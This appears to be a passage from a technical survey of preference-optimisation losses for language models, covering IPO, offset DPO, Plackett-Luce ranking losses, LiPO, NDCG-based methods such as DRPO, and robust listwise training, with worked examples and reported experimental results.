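| Method | Text after the difference | Support for the correct text | Source of the finer labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO-BMC | counts in both responses | extra weight on its differing tokens | GPT-4 edits |
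| RISE | left out after the edited step | likelihood term if its probability falls | the model's own edits |
| Focal alignment | shared lines count only in the chosen program | all its tokens count | GPT-4o revisions and tests |
| TWA | left out after the first error | imitation of text before the error | professional translators |
| Step-DPO | left out after the compared step | none | people or GPT-4 |

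DPO-BMC is the exception, but its pairs are not very close. Jiang and colleagues divided UltraFeedback into six groups by edit distance, where zero means identical. Even the closest group had a distance of 0.45 after editing. When they ran plain DPO on the unedited groups, a middle group had the highest win rate, 10.5%, compared with 7.7% for the closest pairs and 7.9% for the most distant. Step-DPO has no extra support for the chosen step, but its two steps need not be nearly identical.

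The evidence for this explanation is indirect because the experiments mostly measure final scores, not the probability of the shared text. A direct test would track the chosen response's probability on the same near-identical pairs with and without the text after the difference.

The money and compute needed for finer labels vary widely. Jiang and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's edits for 61,135 UltraFeedback pairs cost $876, or about 1.4 cents per pair. Their weights added less than 1% to training time. Wu and colleagues needed about ten model calls per programming task, while a rival method samples 100 programs and runs tests on each. Step labels from sampling take more compute. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses as a baseline a version of Step-DPO that needs at least eight completions per step.

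In some tasks, marking errors in a response may take people little more time than rating it, because they often have to find the error before they can judge the response. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of long answers in which marking and rating took about the same time. Replacing human annotators with a model is harder. When Gemini 1.5 Pro marked errors in translations, its agreement with professional translators, measured as character-level F1, was only 19 out of 100.

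## Ranked lists and graded preferences

A better/worse label doesn't show where a response went wrong, as edits and marked spans do, or how much better the chosen response is. Under the Bradley-Terry model, about 55% of judges will prefer the chosen response if its reward is 0.2 higher than the other's, and about 95% will if it is 3 higher. If a single judge compares one pair of each kind and picks the higher-reward response both times, the two labels are identical.

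### Targets and offsets

With one label per pair, the DPO loss always favours a wider margin between the two responses' log-ratios, however slight the difference in quality. Training on the share of annotators who prefer each response would limit that margin. With β at 0.1, the best margin would be about 2 nats if 55% of annotators preferred one response and about 30 nats if 95% did, but few datasets have several votes per pair.

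IPO, which Azar and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives the gap a fixed target instead. If h is the log-ratio gap (the margin divided by β), the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

The constant τ plays the role of β. With τ at 0.1, the target is 5 nats, and training narrows any gap that exceeds it. The target is the same for every pair, so with a single label per pair, training pushes the slight difference toward the same gap as the large one. If a share α of judges prefers the chosen response and the labels reflect that share, the best gap is (2α − 1)/(2τ), which is 0.5 nats for the slight difference and 4.5 for the large one.

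As with DPO's margin, when two responses differ in one word, the odds at that word must change a lot to reach the target. In the Sydney Harbour Bridge pair, if the later words contribute nothing, the odds of 1932 against 1923 must grow by a factor of e^5, or about 148.

DPO with an offset, which Amini, Vieira and Cotterell proposed in 2024, uses a graded score for each response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{offset}} = -\log \sigma(m - \Delta)$$

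The offset Δ increases with the difference between the two scores. R-DPO has the same form, but its offset depends on length. If Δ equals the reward difference, the pair with the slight difference needs a margin of 2.2 to reach the loss that DPO has at a margin of 2, and the pair with the large difference needs a margin of 5. At the first step, the large pair's gradient is scaled by a factor 73% larger than the slight pair's. The loss still has no minimum at any finite margin, so the offset affects which pairs are weighted most heavily but not where training stops.

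| Loss, with β and τ at 0.1 | Best gap, slight difference | Best gap, large difference |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, one label | no limit | no limit |
| DPO, vote shares | 2 nats | 30 nats |
| IPO, one label | 5 nats | 5 nats |
| IPO, vote shares | 0.5 nats | 4.5 nats |
| DPO with an offset, one label | no limit | no limit, but a stronger push |

### The Plackett-Luce model

Developers can also collect more than two responses to a prompt and rank them. Eight responses have 40,320 possible orders, so one ranking can carry up to 15 bits of information, compared with one bit for a pair. A loss computed on a ranking is called a listwise loss.

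The usual model for rankings is the Plackett-Luce model, which *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023), by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, applies to learning from human feedback. It treats a ranking as a series of choices. The judge picks the best response from the whole list, then the best of those that remain, and so on. If s_k is the score of the response in place k, the probability of the whole ranking is

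$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{s_j}}$$

With two responses, the Plackett-Luce model reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. For three responses scored 1, 0.5 and 0, the exponentials are 2.72, 1.65 and 1. The top response comes first with probability 2.72/5.37, or 0.506, and the middle one then comes second with probability 1.65/2.65, or 0.622. The correct ranking has a probability equal to their product, about 0.315, and the reverse ranking has a probability of 0.070.

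The listwise version of DPO uses the implicit reward as the score and minimises the negative logarithm of this probability. The term β log Z(x) cancels at every stage, as it does for pairs. Preference ranking optimisation (PRO; Song et al., 2024) uses the same formula but scores each response by the model's average log-probability per token.

A simpler option is to split the ranking into all its pairs and apply ordinary DPO to each. The three responses above give three pairs, with probabilities of 0.622, 0.731 and 0.622. Their product is 0.283, slightly below 0.315, because separate judgements can contradict each other in a cycle, which is impossible in a ranking.

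The two losses start training in similar directions. When all three scores are zero, Plackett-Luce changes the scores of the best, middle and worst responses in proportion to +0.67, +0.17 and −0.83, while the loss on the three pairs changes them in proportion to +1, 0 and −1. The main difference is in the middle score, which Plackett-Luce raises slightly and the pairwise loss leaves unchanged.

Neither loss accounts for the size of the quality differences, so both treat a list the same way whether its best response is slightly or much better than the rest. Both also keep widening the gaps between scores.

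### Near-certain preferences

Very wide gaps in preference can make a model's finer judgements unstable. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) examines what the Bradley-Terry model implies about two options that nobody has compared directly. Log-odds are additive in this model, so the preference between A and C follows from those between A and B and between B and C.

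In the paper's example, judges prefer A to B 99% of the time and B to C only 2% of the time. Two models learn the preference between B and C exactly, but for A over B, one learns 99.99% and the other 98.01%. The first model then prefers A to C with a probability of 99.5%, and the second with a probability of 50%. (The paper gives 96% for the first model, which does not match its own formula.) A and C are both far better than B, so the finer comparison between them depends on tiny errors in two nearly certain preferences.

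To test this in a language model, Xu and Kankanhalli ran DPO on Llama 3 8B Instruct with invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. The first animal beat the second in 99% of the training pairs comparing them. The share of pairs in which the second beat the third varied between datasets, and no pair compared the first with the third. Small changes in that share sometimes moved the trained model's preference between the first and third from near 0 to near 1. Some of the large jumps did not happen where the theory predicted. Xu and Kankanhalli attribute this to possible biases in the model and optimisation difficulties.

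They also prove that the region in which one probability changes much faster than another is smaller under Plackett-Luce with three or more options than under Bradley-Terry, and conclude that longer rankings are more robust. This comparison is weaker than it sounds because the Bradley-Terry region covers probabilities of pairwise preferences, while the Plackett-Luce region covers probabilities of entire rankings, which are usually much smaller. Under Plackett-Luce, the chance that A ranks above C is still the Bradley-Terry probability for the same two scores, so the example with 99.5% and 50% is unchanged. A ranking does help if it includes both A and C, because the model then learns from a direct comparison.

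### Weighting by grade and position

Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, borrowed a loss from web search that uses grades as well as order. Search engines often measure a ranking by its discounted cumulative gain (DCG):

$$\text{DCG} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{2^{g_i} - 1}{\log_2(1 + \tau_i)}$$

Here g_i is the grade of response i and τ_i is its place in the model's current ranking. A response adds more to DCG if it has a higher grade or is ranked nearer the top. Dividing DCG by its highest possible value gives the normalised version, NDCG, which is 1 for a perfect order.

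Suppose three responses have grades of 3, 2 and 0. Their gains are 7, 3 and 0, and the discounts for the three places are 1, 1.58 and 2. In the correct order, the DCG is 8.89. LiPO's main loss, LiPO-λ, splits the list into pairs and multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a lambda weight, which is how much the DCG would change if those two responses swapped places.

| Pair | DCG after swapping them | Weight |
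|---|---|---|
| First and second | 7.42 | 1.48 |
| First and third | 5.39 | 3.50 |
| Second and third | 8.50 | 0.39 |

The weights depend on the model's current ranking, and the table gives them for a model that already ranks the responses correctly. If the model ranks them in reverse, the third response is in first place and the second is still in second, and the weight on that pair rises to 1.11.

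Grades let the loss distinguish between lists that have the same order. Liu and colleagues compare a list graded 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 with one graded 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Plackett-Luce treats them alike, but the loss that uses grades gives the pair of first and third responses 50 times as much weight in the first list. But a small weight only slows the growth of a pair's margin, because each pair's loss still has no minimum at a finite margin.

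The discount also makes the loss give little weight to distinctions low in the list. In a list of eight, swapping the top two responses changes the DCG about 21 times as much as swapping the bottom two, even if the difference in gain is the same. The exponential gain adds to this, because a step between two high grades is worth more than a step between two low ones. This weighting makes sense if developers only want the model to write the best response, but it's a poor way to teach a model why a solution with two errors is worse than a solution with one.

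### Results for LiPO

Liu and colleagues trained a T5 model with 770 million parameters to summarise Reddit posts and hold helpful conversations. The model generated eight responses to each prompt, and a larger reward model compared every response with every other. Each response's grade was its average chance of winning these comparisons. The researchers used the same lists to train with each loss, so comparing the results isolates the effect of the loss.

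With PaLM 2 as the judge, LiPO-λ beat the reference texts 68.3% of the time on summaries, compared with 67.1% for both DPO on all pairs and Plackett-Luce. On conversations, the figures were 47.9%, 44.8% and 43.3%, respectively. The confidence intervals are about one point either way, so the gain on summaries is close to the margin of error.

Human raters saw a bigger difference. When shown one summary from each of the three models, they chose LiPO-λ's 40% of the time, DPO's 19% and Plackett-Luce's 16%, and the rest were ties. Average quality on a five-point scale was closer, at 3.80 for LiPO-λ, 3.63 for DPO and 3.67 for Plackett-Luce. For conversations, they chose LiPO-λ's response 27% of the time and each of the other two models' responses 20% of the time.

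Liu and colleagues also used OpenAssistant, a dataset in which people had ranked three responses but not graded them. LiPO-λ won 27.1% of comparisons, DPO 25.5% and Plackett-Luce 23.5%. Grades cannot explain LiPO-λ's lead, because the researchers derived them from the ranks, so they are evenly spaced in every list. The validation set had only 155 prompts, so the lead over DPO amounts to two or three prompts.

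### Optimising NDCG directly

LiPO-λ uses changes in DCG only as weights. Other researchers have tried to train on NDCG itself. This is difficult because NDCG changes only when two responses swap places, and a slight change in the scores usually doesn't swap any, so the gradient is zero.

*Ordinal Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and Yin, 2024) replaces the exact order with a soft permutation, in which each place holds a mixture of responses. If three responses have scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, the first place holds 57% of the first response, 35% of the second and 8% of the third, at the paper's usual setting and before a final rescaling. With gains of 7, 3 and 0, the first place has a value of about 5.1, compared with 7 under the exact order. This value rises smoothly as the first response's score increases, so training has a gradient to follow.

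A lower temperature makes the soft permutation closer to a real sort, but it made the trained model worse. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because exact NDCG is flat in places, which leaves no gradient there, and because enforcing a strict order among several good responses with similar grades can make some of them less likely.

Zhou, Wang and Yu (2024), in *Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking*, use a sorting network for the same purpose. It compares neighbouring responses in several rounds and partly swaps them, to a degree that depends on the difference in their scores. An ordinary sort would swap them fully or not at all. Their method, direct ranking preference optimisation (DRPO), also changes the score. It uses the average log-probability per token, as SimPO does, and adds an offset based on rank instead of grade, which is larger for responses lower in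 the correct ranking. To rank first, the best response must beat the second by a small margin and the eighth by a margin seven times as large, apart from an adjustment based on past scores.

### More responses or a better loss

Papers on listwise losses often compare a method trained on four or eight responses per prompt with DPO trained on only two. A fair test of the loss trains DPO on all the pairs from the same lists. Zhao and colleagues did this with lists of eight responses, some from UltraFeedback and others written by Llama 3 8B. A reward model graded the responses. The table gives win rates against the model before preference training, averaged over AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and two reward models.

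| Training | Qwen2 0.5B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, best against worst | 57.1% | 67.4% |
| DPO, best against each of the others | 58.1% | 79.2% |
| DPO, all pairs | 58.7% | 78.3% |
| Plackett-Luce | 58.2% | 79.4% |
| Lambda weights | 58.8% | 80.7% |
| Soft NDCG | 60.2% | 80.9% |

For Mistral, moving from one pair to all pairs added 10.9 points and replacing DPO with the soft NDCG loss added another 2.6, so most of the gain came from the extra responses. The single-pair run used a different β, but the researchers chose the β that performed best for each method. For the much smaller Qwen model, the two steps added 1.6 and 1.5 points.

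Comparing the best response with each of the others did about as well as using all 28 pairs. Adding the 21 pairs that don't include the best response, which contain all the information about how the other seven rank against each other, raised Qwen's win rate by 0.6 points and lowered Mistral's by a point. Win rates mostly measure a model's best writing, so they might not reflect a better ability to judge weak responses. The results still suggest that developers who want better output lose little by ignoring how the other seven rank.

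Zhou and colleagues report larger gains from the loss. They generated extra responses to HH-RLHF prompts to make lists of eight, then graded the responses with a reward model. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer to the dataset's chosen response. PiRank is an older method for differentiable sorting.

| Training | Qwen1.5 0.5B | Qwen1.5 1.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 20.3% | 37.4% |
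| DPO, one pair | 28.3% | 47.6% |
| DPO, all pairs | 33.9% | 56.2% |
| Plackett-Luce | 35.7% | 55.1% |
| PRO | 28.4% | 37.6% |
| LiPO-λ | 35.6% | 63.0% |
| PiRank | 26.1% | 50.7% |
| PiRank with DRPO's score | 42.4% | 66.6% |
| DRPO | 42.8% | 69.1% |

Using all the pairs raised DPO's win rate by 5.6 and 8.6 points on the two models, and DRPO raised it by a further 8.9 and 12.9. Much of DRPO's lead comes from its new score. Giving that score to PiRank raised its win rate by 16 points on both models and left it 0.4 and 2.5 points behind DRPO. In a separate test with the smaller model, DRPO's win rate fell to 38.3% without the new score and to 33.1% without the NDCG loss, so both contribute. Many of the win rates in the table have uncertainties of several points.

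The choice of score also matters a lot for Plackett-Luce in these results. Liu and colleagues treat PRO and the listwise version of DPO as the same method, but here the two methods differ by more than 17 points on the larger model. PRO barely improved on supervised fine-tuning.

On UltraFeedback, Mistral 7B trained with DRPO reached a length-adjusted win rate of 26.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 25.3% for LiPO-λ and 15.1% for DPO. On MT-Bench, the three were within 0.1 points of each other. Zhou and colleagues did not test DPO on all pairs, so the 11-point gap between DRPO and DPO reflects both the extra responses and the new loss. They also left out SimPO, the method that scores responses most like DRPO does. SimPO reached 21.5% in a similar experiment by Meng and colleagues with one pair per prompt.

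Low ranking accuracy in DPO models was part of the motivation for DRPO. Zhou and colleagues found that ranking accuracy, NDCG and win rate rose together across successive checkpoints, but they did not compare DRPO's final ranking accuracy with that of the other losses. Chen and colleagues also found that accuracy and win rate rose together at first, but the two stopped rising together as the model moved further from its starting point, so the correlation might not hold in longer runs.

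*Language Chain in Alignment* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for languages other than English, and its results also make it hard to separate the effect of the data from that of the loss. The method applies lambda weights to four responses to each prompt: a good and a bad one in the prompt's language, and their English equivalents. For Llama 3 8B, its length-adjusted win rate over the fine-tuned model was 68.5% in Korean and 61.8% in Swahili, against 65.0% and 46.2% for DPO. DPO used the same texts but compared responses only within the same language. The researchers report gains under several weighting schemes and credit the cross-language ordering itself, which suggests that the gains come more from the comparisons than from the exact weights.

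### Whole rankings or their pairs

If most of the benefit comes from seeing more responses, Plackett-Luce may have little advantage over splitting the ranking into pairs, though in theory it has some. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) cites Zhu, Jordan and Jiao as showing that learning from whole rankings uses data more efficiently in the long run than treating the pairs as independent. The pairs are not independent because a judge who ranks A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C.

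*Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (Lee, Yi and Oh, 2025) points out that the guarantees in earlier work on rankings did not improve with the length of the list and could get worse. According to a summary by Katkuri and colleagues, the paper shows that longer rankings can reduce the data needed if the options are informative, but that splitting the same rankings into pairs was faster to compute and worked better in experiments.

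In a matched test, Katkuri and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna rank images of a simulated robot arm by how close the arm was to finishing a task. They trained one reward model on the rankings with Plackett-Luce and another on pairs from rankings collected in the same way, then used each model to train the robot. The table shows the success rates for pairs first and Plackett-Luce second.

| Images per ranking | Open a drawer | Close a door | Press a button |
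|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 83%, 74% | 44%, 40% | 36%, 22% |
| 4 | 84%, 86% | 52%, 48% | 45%, 41% |
| 5 | 89%, 81% | 47%, 54% | 7%, 26% |

Pairs did better in six of the nine cases. None of the differences, including the 19-point gap in the last cell, was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. With only five runs per setting and standard errors of up to 22 points, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

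The language-model experiments are more informative, although they were designed to test other losses. Liu and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, and Zhou and colleagues all trained models on the same lists with Plackett-Luce and with DPO on all pairs. In seven comparisons across their datasets and models, using the PaLM 2 or GPT-4 judge or Zhao and colleagues' average, the two methods always scored within two points of each other. DPO on all pairs scored higher in four, Plackett-Luce scored higher in two, and one was a tie. For lists of three to eight responses, the choice between the two methods seems to matter less than the number of responses or the use of grades.

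### Errors in the ranking

Longer lists require finer judgements, and some of these will be wrong. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, add protection against this to the Plackett-Luce loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = (1-\rho)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}}(\text{observed ranking}) + \rho\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}}(\text{worst ranking})$$

The worst ranking is the one that gives the current model the highest loss. Wu and colleagues prove that this is always the reverse of the model's own order, so a program only has to sort the scores rather than check all 40,320 possible rankings of a list of eight.

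The added term also limits the margins. With two responses and ρ at 0.05, the loss reaches its minimum when the model gives the chosen response a 95% chance of winning, at a margin of about 2.9. Beyond that margin, the penalty for being confidently wrong outweighs the gain. Like IPO's target, this limit is the same for slight and large differences between responses.

In their main experiment, Wu and colleagues trained models on corrupted rankings of UltraFeedback's four responses per prompt and tested them on clean rankings. They measured performance with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The table gives results for Qwen3 8B.

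| Training rankings | DPO, one pair | Plackett-Luce | Robust, ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 |
| Closest neighbours swapped in every list | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 |
| A lower response moved to the top of every list | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 |

A tau of 0.362 means that the model ordered about 68% of pairs correctly, compared with 66% for DPO. This small gain may come from the extra responses, because DPO used only one pair from each list. For Qwen3 0.6B, DPO did slightly better than Plackett-Luce on clean data, at 0.298 against 0.288.

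The second row shows the effect of swapping the two neighbours with the closest scores, which reverses the finest distinction in every training list. A model that learned these swapped orderings perfectly would get one pair in six wrong, and its tau would fall by 0.33. The Plackett-Luce model's tau fell by only 0.04, which suggests that it had learned little from the closest pairs and that its ranking ability came mostly from larger differences. The robust loss made almost no difference here and helped mainly when the top of the list was wrong.

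Wu and colleagues also trained models on their own responses, which a reward model ranked during training. Without the robust term, four responses per prompt were no better than two. GPT-4 preferred the 8B model's answers to the dataset's chosen responses 23.8% of the time with four and 25.0% with two. With the robust term (ρ = 0.05), the figures were 28.9% with four and 27.7% with two. The researchers attribute the lack of improvement without the term to the reward model's errors on finer comparisons. Similarity between the responses may also have contributed, since responses from a single model resemble each other more than those in Zhao and colleagues' lists, which came from several models and always included the two best and the two worst.

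### One score for each response

Lists and grades refine the comparison between responses, but each response still gets only one score. Like DPO, the Plackett-Luce loss gives every token in a response the same weight. At the start of training on a list of three, that weight is 0.67β for tokens in the best response and −0.83β for tokens in the worst.

Adding responses to a ranked list narrows down the possible explanations for the ranking. A list of eight responses, each with 200 tokens, determines at most seven independent differences between scores, but the model assigns 1,600 token rewards. The seven differences help most when the responses vary in a controlled way. For example, one sentence about the bridge might have the right year and the right traffic figure, a second only the right year, and a third neither. Ranking them in that order isolates the traffic figure in one comparison and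 the year in the other. Two edited pairs made from the same sentences would be just as informative, because the differences between the sentences show which words matter.
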